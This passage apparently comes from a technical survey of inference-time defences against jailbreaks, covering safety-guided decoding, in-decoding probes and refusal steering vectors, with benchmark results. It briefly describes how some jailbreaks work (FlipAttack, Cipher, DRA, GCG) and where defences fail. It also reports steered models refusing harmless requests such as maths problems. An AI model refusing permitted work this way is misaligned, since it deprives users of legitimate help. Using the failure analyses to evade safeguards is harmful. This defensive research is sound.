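ARGS, from 2024, adds the score to the probability. As Einbinder and colleagues describe it, ARGS takes the most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest p + wV, where w is a weight. At w = 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.2, so ARGS picks B. If w were below 0.57, it would pick A.

Addition makes it harder to exclude implausible tokens, because a low probability can lower a token's score by at most one point. Take a third token with a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0.99. At w = 10 it scores 9.91, more than B's 9.30. Under the exponential rule with λ = 10, B would still be about twelve times as likely. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this family with log p in place of p. Adding wV to log p and applying the softmax is the same as multiplying p by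 exp(wV), so the logarithm accounts for the difference between the additive and exponential rules.

Another additive method needs no classifier of its own. In DIESEL, which Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2025), in *DIESEL*, introduced, the operator writes a list of unwanted concepts in plain language, such as "violence and violent crimes". A small off-the-shelf model with about 24 million weights turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of the five most probable tokens, the program compares the answer so far, including that token, with every concept on the list. The safety score γ is 1 minus the greatest similarity, and the program picks the token with the highest

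p + 15 · d · γ

where d is the difference between the highest and lowest γ among the five. When the candidates are about equally safe, d is small and the original probabilities decide. A gap of 0.05 gives the safest candidate an advantage of only 0.04 over the least safe, while a gap of 0.2 gives it 0.6. If no candidate reaches a γ of 0.6, the program stops and returns a refusal.

Against an attack that adapts its prompts to each model, DIESEL cut the success rate from 93% to 22% on Llama 3 and from 88% to 24% on Mistral 7B. It did less well on Vicuna against GCG, where 40% of attacks still succeeded. Ratings of answers to ordinary questions fell by 5 to 8%. Unlike V, DIESEL's score measures what the text already resembles. A token can look harmless and still lead to a dangerous answer, and the program can't remove it later. Ganon and colleagues also expect the method to work less well on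 vague categories such as misinformation, because a misleading sentence need not resemble any concept on the list.

### Barring tokens below a threshold

All these rules can change an answer that was already going to be safe. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to do this less often. The program keeps only tokens with V of at least c and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

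q(y) = p(y) / (total p of the tokens with V ≥ c), if V(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The table gives the probability that the program chooses token A under each rule. In the second case, A is nearly as safe as B.

| Rule | A has V = 0.2, B has 0.9 | A has V = 0.8, B has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| ARGS, w = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |

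When both tokens are acceptable, only the filter leaves the probabilities alone.

Suppose the operator requires the next token to have a value of at least 0.5 on average. Under the exponential rule, λ = 0.8 is enough to meet that requirement in the first case, because B's high value makes up for A's low one. A keeps a probability of 0.57 even though only a fifth of its continuations are safe. The filter would remove A because it applies the requirement to each token separately.

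If V were exact, filtering couldn't make the model less safe, because removing the lowest values from an average raises it. Every answer the program begins would have a probability of at least c of ending safely. The program also couldn't get stuck after the first token, because V at any point is the average of the values one token later, and at least one of those must be as high as the average.

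### The bound on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the original model would have finished the answer safely anyway. Let p now stand for the chance that the unguided answer to a given prompt is safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among answers that would have ended safely, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p

If p is 0.9 for every prompt, (1 − p)/p is 1/9. At c = 0.2 the bound is 0.25 × 1/9, or 2.8%. At c = 0.5 it is 1 × 1/9, or 11.1%.

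The proof follows the odds that the answer will be unsafe, relative to the odds at the start:

S = [(1 − V)/V] × [p/(1 − p)]

S starts at 1 because V equals p before the first token. Among answers that end safely, the expected next value of S is always its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity reaches a level L with a probability of at most 1/L if it starts at 1 and can't be negative. For p = 0.9, V can fall below 0.5 only if S rises above 9, so the probability of this is at most 1/9. V can fall below 0.2 only if S rises above 36, which has a probability of at most 1/36.

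The average in the bound covers safe answers only, so prompts with a high p count for more. This average equals the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones across all prompts. At c = 0.5, the bound is about 16% when 86% of answers are safe. For a set of prompts that the model answers safely only half the time, the bound is 100% and so sets no limit.

### Restoring the guarantee by calibration

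The fair-game argument holds for the true V. An estimate of V can drift downwards during a safe answer, or be too low throughout, which the weighting of unsafe examples would encourage. The share of safe answers whose estimate falls below c can then exceed the bound.

Einbinder and colleagues fix this with conformal risk control, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from held-out data. They let the unguided model answer 1,000 new prompts, keep the answers the judge rates safe, and record the lowest V̂ in each. The filter would have interfered with an answer exactly when its lowest V̂ was below c. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of needless interventions, α, and the program picks the highest c that keeps the rate within α. Of n safe answers, at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 may have a lowest V̂ below c, where the brackets mean rounding down. On HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, about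 860 of the 1,000 answers were safe, so at α = 5% at most 42 may have a lowest V̂ below c.

The guarantee then holds for any classifier, however poor, provided that the safe answers in use resemble those in the held-out set. With a bad classifier, the program has to choose a lower threshold, which reduces protection. The guarantee covers interference with safe answers but does not cover whether unsafe ones are caught.

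### Results for the filter

The tests used three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. On HH-RLHF, 84% of the unguided answers were safe. These are the results with the filter at five settings of α.

| α | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
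| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At the strictest limit on interference, the filter did not measurably improve safety. To raise the share of safe answers from 84% to 93.5%, the operator has to accept changes to as many as 45% of the answers that were already safe. Results on BeaverTails were similar, with 86% of answers safe before guidance, 86.5% at α = 5% and 90% at α = 45%. A changed answer is often still useful, since the filter only redirects the text.

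The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to count an answer to a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so the score should fall somewhat whenever safety improves. The differences between neighbouring rows are also within the margin of error, about 3.5 points for helpfulness.

In these tests, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS (a related method that rejects and redraws tokens) used the same estimate of V, and all three changed every answer. The filter's answers stayed closer than theirs to the original model's on every dataset, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, the third dataset, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness no better than the other three methods.

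The tests are limited in two ways. The prompts were ordinary questions, some of them harmful, and none used jailbreaks. The same model also labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers, so the classifier could have learned that model's peculiarities. The researchers agreed with the model's judgments on 91.4% of a sample of 280 answers, which does not rule this out.

### When the scorer is wrong

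An error in V̂ can change the probabilities the exponential rule gives without changing what the filter bars. In the first example, suppose the classifier rates A at 0.3 instead of 0.2 and B at 0.8 instead of 0.9. At λ = 5, the exponential rule gives A a probability of 0.16, more than double the correct figure. The filter at c = 0.5 still bars A and allows B.

Near the threshold, classifier errors affect the filter more than the exponential rule. If the true values are 0.45 and 0.55 and the classifier swaps them, the filter always chooses A when it should never choose it, while the exponential rule raises A's probability only from 0.59 to 0.79. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter is less sensitive to error when few likely tokens have values near c. How many do depends on the model and the prompts.

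They also tested this by adding random noise to V̂ at every step. With noise twice as large as the ordinary variation of V̂ along an answer, the filter still produced 94.5% safe answers on HH-RLHF, compared with 89.0% for Controlled Decoding. The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, where even the largest possible difference in V changes the odds between two tokens by only 22%. Noise in the score therefore has little influence, and the comparison hardly tests whether the exponential rule magnifies errors. Independent noise is also a mild test, because the next step may correct an error in the last one. A classifier that consistently misjudges one type of request would do more damage.

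Some of the published examples show the filter making answers worse. When asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the original model went on to discuss the harm this causes. With the filter, the model began its answer the same way, but then said it would help readers recognise such behaviour and listed tactics.

The program can also fail to find an acceptable token. In practice it draws up to 40 candidates from the model, and if V̂ is below c for all of them, it takes the best one. On HH-RLHF this happened in fewer than 10% of answers for α up to 65%, but in 68% at α = 85%.

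### Asking the model while it writes

A model that has fallen for a jailbreak sometimes finishes a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, take this as a sign that the model's predictions contain information about harm even while it complies. Their method, SafeProbing, extracts that information without changing the answer. At randomly chosen points, the program adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished text and calculates how probable "illegal and unethical" would be as the continuation. If w₁…wₙ are the tokens of that phrase, the measure is

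L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | the text so far, the added words, w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

A low L means the warning fits. If L drops below 2.0 (a typical probability of about 13.5% per token), the program stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. SafeProbing does not change the next-token probabilities, so it is closer to a filter than to guidance, but it acts before the answer is complete.

The original model writes the answer, and a lightly fine-tuned copy probes the unfinished text. Zhao and colleagues trained the copy on about 1,000 examples to widen the gap between harmful and harmless text. The original model also worked fairly well as its own probe. On Qwen2.5 7B, it stopped 90.3% of attacks across three types, compared with 93.1% for the fine-tuned copy.

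SafeProbing raised the average defence success rate across seven kinds of jailbreak from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral 7B. SafeDecoding, using experts trained by Zhao and colleagues, reached 32.7% and 19.3%. Most of these attacks are newer than those in SafeDecoding's original tests. SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, and Qwen's score in school mathematics stayed the same.

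The timing of the probe made a large difference. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a library of strategies, a single probe at the end of the answer gave Qwen a defence success rate of 28.8%. Probing after 5% of the tokens gave 93.1%, and probing after 20% gave 96.0%. Harmful answers often close with harmless remarks, and the probe responds mainly to the text just before it. In one answer about identity theft, L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.07 in the middle and 5.29 after the closing paragraph.

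Performance varied more on other models. Against DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, the defence success rate was 75% on Llama-3.1 8B, 69% on Qwen3 8B and 61% on GLM-4 9B. Zhao and colleagues did not tailor the attack prompts to the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for wording that makes the warning seem out of place, and the experiments don't measure how well that would work.

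In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) use the model's activations to choose each token. They train a simple classifier on the top-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. During decoding, the program computes the activation that would follow each of the k most probable tokens and picks the token with the highest classifier score.

Choosing the highest score tends to select a refusal, even though a high score stands for a harmful request. Zeng and colleagues found that, after a harmful request, words of refusal leave the activation closer to the "harmful" side than words of compliance do. The classifier had been trained only on requests and couldn't sort individual tokens into safe and unsafe, but it could rank the candidates at one step, which is all the program requires.

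The table gives results on Vicuna-7B for plain requests, without jailbreaks.

| Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | Root Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 89% | 21% | 16% |
| Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4% | 64% | 0% |

The method's main advantage over SafeDecoding is less over-refusal. Llama 2 already refused 64% of the XSTest prompts, and the method left that rate unchanged. It can't produce a refusal if none of the k candidates leads to one, or avoid refusing if all of them do. It therefore depends on the original model's refusal training, much as the contrastive methods do.

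### Putting a price on harm

V measures only safety. An operator usually wants helpful answers too, and can combine a reward model, which scores helpfulness, with a cost model, which scores harm:

r(x, y) − μ · c(x, y)

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x, c is the cost, and μ is the weight given to the cost (λ in the original paper). Operators have usually set such a weight by hand, but Chittepu and colleagues calculate it from a limit on the average cost. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and estimates the average cost at different weights. A higher weight never raises that average, so the program can use binary search to approximate the lowest weight that meets the limit.

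The calculation is exact for a procedure that chooses among complete answers with probabilities proportional to

p(y | x) · exp((r − μc)/β)

where β sets how closely the choice must follow the original model. Best-of-N, which writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, approximates this. Applied to single tokens, the same price is only a rule of thumb. The correct probability of a token would require an average over everything that could follow it, and r and c score finished answers.

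Tests on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with Llama-3.2 3B support this difference. The calibrated safety penalty weight was 0.6. With best-of-N, a weight of 0 gave very harmful answers, and a weight of 2.0 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. The token-by-token methods scored lower on helpfulness than the model they were guiding. ARGS did badly because it scored fragments with a reward model trained on complete answers. Controlled Decoding, which learns a value for unfinished answers, was the best of the token-by-token methods when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

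Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of cost limit, still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety with either set of judges. The evidence for the calibrated penalty weight depends on the judge, since GPT-4o mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with the weight. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini rated general quality instead of separating helpfulness from harmlessness, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. But those scoring models come from the group that published BeaverTails, the dataset behind the experiment's reward and cost models, so both sets of models may reflect a definition of harm that GPT-4o mini doesn't use. A limit on average cost also allows rare but severe failures if the other answers are mild enough.

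### Cost per token

Scoring every candidate token can take a lot of computation, because the program has to run the model on the text with each candidate added. Value-filtered decoding avoids most of this computation by drawing and scoring one token first. If the token passes, the program needs that run for the next step anyway. It draws and scores the other 39 candidates only if the first is rejected. Speed therefore depends on how often the filter rejects tokens. On HH-RLHF, it fell from 68.9 tokens per second at the mildest setting to 44.7 at the strictest.

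The next table compares running times for other methods with those of the unguided model. The figures come from different experiments run on different hardware. RAIN, which Ganon and colleagues used as a baseline, searches ahead through possible continuations and backtracks.

| Method | Time relative to no guidance |
|---|---|
| SafeProbing, 5% of tokens | 1.12 |
| SafeProbing, 20% of tokens | 1.48 |
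| DIESEL, 7B and 8B models | 1.34–1.46 |
| Root Defence, Vicuna-7B, full model for each candidate | 1.96 |
| Root Defence, Vicuna-7B, with helper network | 0.57 |
| RAIN, 7B and 8B models | 8.9–22.6 |

Root Defence is faster than the unguided model only because a small helper network predicts the next activation in place of the full stack of layers. The same kind of shortcut can speed up a model with no safety layer, so the speedup doesn't come from the guidance. DIESEL's overhead shrinks as the main model grows, because its text-comparison model stays the same size, and was 3% on Vicuna-33B. Best-of-N generates the most text, since the model has to write N complete answers for every one the user receives.

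## Steering vectors that push a model towards refusal

Steering acts earlier than the methods described so far. It adds a vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs, and the remaining layers use the changed values. SafeInfer includes such a vector, though most of its protection came from its decoding step. A vector that points towards refusal can make a model refuse almost any jailbreak, but it also makes the model refuse many harmless requests. Research since 2024 has mostly tried to limit the effect to harmful requests.

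### Computing the refusal direction

The refusal direction is the difference between two average activations. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, gave a model 720 harmful prompts and sorted them by whether it refused or complied. At each layer they then calculated

r = (average of h over refused prompts) − (average of h over answered prompts)

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the answer begins.

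Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If the model refused two prompts with activations (8, −1) and (10, 0), the average activation is (9, −0.5). If it answered two others with activations (3, −1) and (5, 0), the average is (4, −0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the refusal direction, r = (5, 0).

To steer the model, the program replaces h with

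h′ = h + λr

where λ is the guidance strength. At λ = 0.5, the answered prompt at (3, −1) moves to (5.5, −1), halfway to the refused prompt at (8, −1). A λ that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. (A negative λ pushes the model away from refusal, which a later section covers.)

Research groups differ in which prompts they compare. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), which made the method popular, compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. The difference between them includes both what makes a prompt harmful and what makes the model refuse. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares only harmful prompts, as Sheng and colleagues do, to isolate the refusal.

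In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue that a model may have several distinct kinds of refusal, each with its own cluster of activations, and that a single average dilutes them. They instead build a vector from the separate clusters. It changes behaviour across several model families, but they don't claim it is stronger than the best ordinary vectors, so the simple difference remains the usual choice.

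### Why adding a vector produces refusals

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through three open models. They computed the main vector from just 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

A layer's two main parts are attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token separately. Attention scores determine how much weight each earlier token receives, and attention values determine what information the model copies from it. Cheng and colleagues steered the models to refuse harmless requests while holding one part at a time at its unsteered values. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the models still answered, so a high figure means the steering depended on that part.

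| Part shielded from the steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention scores | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Attention values | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Vector's direct effect on attention values | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Steering therefore works mostly by changing what the model copies between tokens, and hardly at all by changing which tokens it attends to. A short calculation makes this plausible. Let aⱼ be the attention scores, which add up to one, and let W be the matrix that turns an activation into the content to be copied. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the steered output is

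Σⱼ aⱼW(hⱼ + λr) = Σⱼ aⱼWhⱼ + λWr

The program adds the same vector at every token, so the extra term λWr comes out the same however the model distributes its attention.

Cheng and colleagues also converted Wr into the vocabulary words it favours. In Gemma, one part of the attention mechanism favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and other parts favoured "never" and "seriously". These words appeared even where the same conversion of the steering vector gave only meaningless fragments.

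About 8 to 11% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, whereas randomly chosen sets twice that size recovered less than 10%. In Gemma and Llama, vectors trained in two other ways pointed in quite different directions from the simple difference, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), yet their effects ran through largely the same connections. Setting 85 to 96% of the numbers in a vector to zero, depending on the model, preserved most of its effect.

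The study explains how the push towards refusal spreads, but it explains much less about what the MLPs do with it. It covers models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each steered at one layer.

### The cost to harmless requests

Sheng and colleagues measured the effect of adding r to every prompt. They disguised 100 harmful questions from AdvBench with seven known jailbreaks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused. They measured usefulness on the 250 safe questions in XSTest, the general requests in AlpacaEval, and 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500, a harder set of competition mathematics. AlpacaEval scores are win rates, with the unsteered model set at 50%. All three models date from 2024.

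| Measure | Llama-3.1 8B, unsteered | Llama-3.1 8B, steered | Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | Qwen2.5 7B, steered | Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | Gemma 2 9B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused, average | 48.0% | 100% | 20.6% | 100% | 24.7% | 99.4% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered | 92.4% | 4.0% | 97.2% | 71.6% | 82.0% | 6.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 4.5% | 50.0% | 3.5% |
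| MATH500 | 45.0% | 37.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% | 44.0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 65.0% | 96.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% | 0% |

With steering, Llama refused every jailbreak, but it also refused nearly every safe question that merely sounded dangerous. It even refused to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*. The damage differed between models. Llama could still solve most GSM8K problems, while Qwen answered most XSTest questions but could no longer do mathematics.

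The perfect defence scores probably include some broken answers. In one published example, the harmful request was encoded as a string of letters and digits, and steered Llama replied with an encoded string that decodes to near-gibberish. That answer is harmless, but an operator wouldn't want it. The judge, GPT-4o, could only label answers "reject" or "jailbreak", and steered Llama scored 100% on that type of attack. If the example came from the test set, GPT-4o counted the near-gibberish as a refusal.

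Lowering λ reduces the damage and the protection together. A better trade-off requires the program to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently.

### Applying the vector only when a condition is met

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, adds r only if the prompt's activation passes a test. The test uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which captures the main difference between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. In its simplest form, the program measures how closely h lines up with c:

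s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

and then applies the rule

h′ = h + λr if s > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

where θ is a threshold. In the two-number example, let c be (1, −2) and θ be 0.5. The harmful prompt at (3, −1) has s = 0.71, so the program steers the model. A harmless prompt at (4, 2) has s = 0, so the program leaves it alone. Once the condition is met, the program keeps adding the vector for the rest of the answer.

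At some layers, harmful prompts are less similar to c than harmless ones are, so the comparison has to be reversed. A search over the training examples determines the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model built on Llama 3, the resulting rule was to steer whenever the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

Lee and colleagues computed c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives refusal rates for three models.

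| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Refusals of harmless requests barely increased. The harmful requests contained no jailbreaks, so this experiment doesn't show how well CAST handles disguised requests.

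Conditions can also be narrower than "harmful". An operator can compute one vector for hate speech and another for requests for legal advice, and have the model refuse when either condition is met. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This worked better for subjects very different from the rest. For instance, a model restricted to legal questions answered more requests on other subjects than a model restricted to hate speech did.

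### A matrix that leaves harmless prompts alone

AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no test with a matrix Δ that computes a separate steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero when h comes from a harmless prompt and close to r when h comes from a harmful one.

Return to the two-number example, with r = (5, 0), and suppose that the harmless activations lie along a line: (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3). For each of them, the first number minus twice the second is zero. The matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 0) computes exactly this quantity and puts it in the first position:

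Δ(4, 2) = (4 − 2×2, 0) = (0, 0)

Δ(3, −1) = (3 − 2×(−1), 0) = (5, 0) = r

At λ = 0.5, the harmless prompt stays at (4, 2) and the harmful one moves to (5.5, −1). Ordinary steering would have moved the harmless prompt to (6.5, 2).

The matrix has no threshold, so the size of its push grows with a prompt's distance from the line. A harmless prompt slightly off the line, at (5, 2), gets Δh = (1, 0), one fifth of the full push. A harmless prompt at (3, 2), on the other side of the line, gets (−1, 0), a slight push away from refusal. The method therefore works better when new harmless prompts closely resemble the ones used to build the matrix.

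With thousands of numbers per activation, Sheng and colleagues build Δ in two stages. They first collect the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations are strongest. Directions in which they are exactly zero form the null space, and a matrix that responds only to those directions gives zero on every harmless prompt in the collection. Real activations are seldom exactly zero in any direction, so the researchers treat the weakest 60% of directions as if they were. They then choose the Δ, restricted to these weak directions, that minimises

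‖ΔH − R‖² + ρ‖Δ‖²

where H holds the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts, every column of R is a copy of r, and ρ sets a penalty on large entries in the matrix. This problem has an exact solution, which took about 90 seconds to compute for Llama-3.1 8B. Fine-tuning the same model to refuse, with the same amount of data, took 20 minutes and gave a lower average defence success rate, 69% compared with 92%.

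Using the weakest 60% of directions is a compromise between safety and usefulness. When AlphaSteer could use only the weakest 10%, Llama refused 82% of jailbreaks and remained as useful as before. When it could use 99%, Llama refused 99% of jailbreaks, but its GSM8K score fell to 33%.

### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues ran CAST and AlphaSteer through the same tests as plain steering.

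| Measure | Llama-3.1 8B, CAST | Llama-3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | Qwen2.5 7B, CAST | Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | Gemma 2 9B, CAST | Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused, average | 80.6% | 91.9% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 73.0% | 98.2% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered | 90.0% | 91.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 31.1% | 48.1% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 48.5% |
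| MATH500 | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% | 43.0% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% | 79.0% |

AlphaSteer raised the average defence success rate from 48% to 92% on Llama, from 21% to 97% on Qwen and from 25% to 98% on Gemma. Llama's seven scores average 49% and 93%, slightly more than the published figures. No usefulness score fell by more than three points. The weakest result was on Llama against Cipher, an attack that hides requests in codes and still succeeded 37% of the time.

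The test questions came from AdvBench, which also supplied 420 of the harmful prompts used to compute r. Sheng and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept all seven attack types out of the training data, but the test questions would still have resembled the training prompts in subject and style. Each mathematics test had 100 problems, so a difference of one or two points means little.

In a harder test, GCG searched for 200 steps against the steered model itself instead of reusing strings found for the unsteered one. The model resisted 57.5% of these attacks without steering, 79.5% with plain steering and 95.5% with AlphaSteer. A longer search might succeed more often.

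Protection against some unfamiliar attacks was sensitive to small changes in the steering strength λ. FlipAttack reverses the order of characters or words in a request, so the model has to reconstruct it. At λ = 0.4, AlphaSteer on Llama stopped 2%, 0% and 15% of attacks in three FlipAttack variants. At λ = 0.5, the setting used in the main tests, it stopped 99%, 84% and 100%. An operator who tested only more common attacks and chose the slightly lower strength would have had little protection against FlipAttack.

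The amount of harmless data also matters. When Sheng and colleagues cut it from about 14,000 prompts to 3,000, the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 58%, and with 1,000 prompts it was 48%. A smaller collection covers fewer of the directions found in harmless requests, so the matrix steers more harmless requests towards refusal. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that also read images.

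### Why CAST failed at mathematics

Lee and colleagues found that CAST left harmless requests almost untouched, but Sheng and colleagues found that all three models scored zero on two mathematics tests when using it. Kwon and colleagues later got nearly the same result. With CAST, Llama-3.1 8B's score fell from 31.8% to 1.4% on MATH500 and from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 47.2% to 3.0% on MATH500 and from 82.9% to 1.1% on GSM8K.

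Both groups examined the condition and found that most mathematics problems met it, so the program steered the model to refuse them. The likely cause is the choice of harmless examples, which Lee and colleagues drew from Alpaca for both training and testing. The threshold only had to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions. Mathematics problems differ from both, and the test couldn't show how the threshold would affect them or other kinds of text.

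The reversed comparison may have made this worse. Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST steered Llama whenever the similarity was below the threshold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so their similarity is close to zero. A prompt unlike anything in the training data could therefore fall below the threshold and trigger a refusal.

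AlphaSteer handled unfamiliar mathematics much better. Its harmless data included 900 mathematics problems, but when Sheng and colleagues removed them, Qwen's GSM8K score fell only from 95% to 91% and the other two models lost at most one point. Activations for mathematics apparently lie mostly in the same directions as those for other harmless text. CAST can't use this overlap because it reduces each activation to a single number before deciding whether to steer.

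The failure isn't inevitable. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned CAST's settings on separate validation data and then measured its effect on MMLU. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models that had failed at mathematics, lost only 0.07 points with CAST, compared with 6.2 points with plain steering. MMLU is multiple-choice and only partly about mathematics, so it isn't equivalent to the earlier test. CAST's side effects evidently depend heavily on its setup, and an operator would need to test it on every kind of request that users are likely to send.

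Other selective methods can fail in similar ways. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to how harmful the prompt seems. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, it barely affected Llama's mathematics performance but cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 82.9% to 7.4%. Their own method measures how closely the activation aligns with the refusal direction at each layer and steers only if the average over all layers is positive. On Llama, 96% of the prompts it steered were harmful, though it missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. When they used a single layer instead of the average on Qwen, the method steered almost every prompt.

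### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

Canesse and colleagues tested requests that are much closer than XSTest or mathematics problems to the jailbreaks that steering is meant to stop. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, along with ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the request but changed its subject, and five used the same dangerous words in an innocent question.

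Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests (the originals and their variants) that the model refused, then the share of harmless neighbours that it didn't refuse.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40.1% / 98.6% | 32.2% / 99.2% | 31.2% / 97.1% | 18.2% / 98.8% |
| Plain steering | 95.6% / 66.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |
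| CAST | 82.5% / 82.4% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 58.5% / 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 84.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.6% / 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 94.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% |

AlphaSteer again had a much better balance than plain steering, but Llama still refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours, mostly those that shared the structure of a harmful request. General ability also fell, by 2.5 points on MMLU for Llama, 4.9 for Qwen and just over 10 for both Mistral and Gemma. Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness, but they tested on other benchmarks and, apart from Llama, other models.

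A broad test can also miss the damage. CAST hardly affected Llama's MMLU score, but it cut the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared AlphaSteer with a method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off between reducing toxic text and preserving MMLU scores on all three models, most clearly on Qwen2.5 7B. The competing method's developers ran the comparison, and it tested toxicity instead of jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence of how well AlphaSteer handles refusals.

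### Steering the rest of the answer

Refusal vectors tend to produce short, stock refusals. Kwon and colleagues add a second vector to make the model explain its refusals and suggest a safe alternative. To obtain it, they have the model refuse the same harmful requests twice, first with an explanation and an alternative, then in a single sentence. They subtract the average activations of the one-sentence refusals from those of the fuller ones, then remove the part of the resulting vector that points along the refusal direction.

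The program begins with strong refusal steering and gradually reduces it. At token i of a maximum of T, the strengths are

λ_refusal = a(1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alternative = b(1 + √(i/T))

For Llama, a was 1.5, b was 1.0 and T was 512. By token 128, the refusal strength had halved to 0.75 and the strength of the other vector had risen to 1.5.

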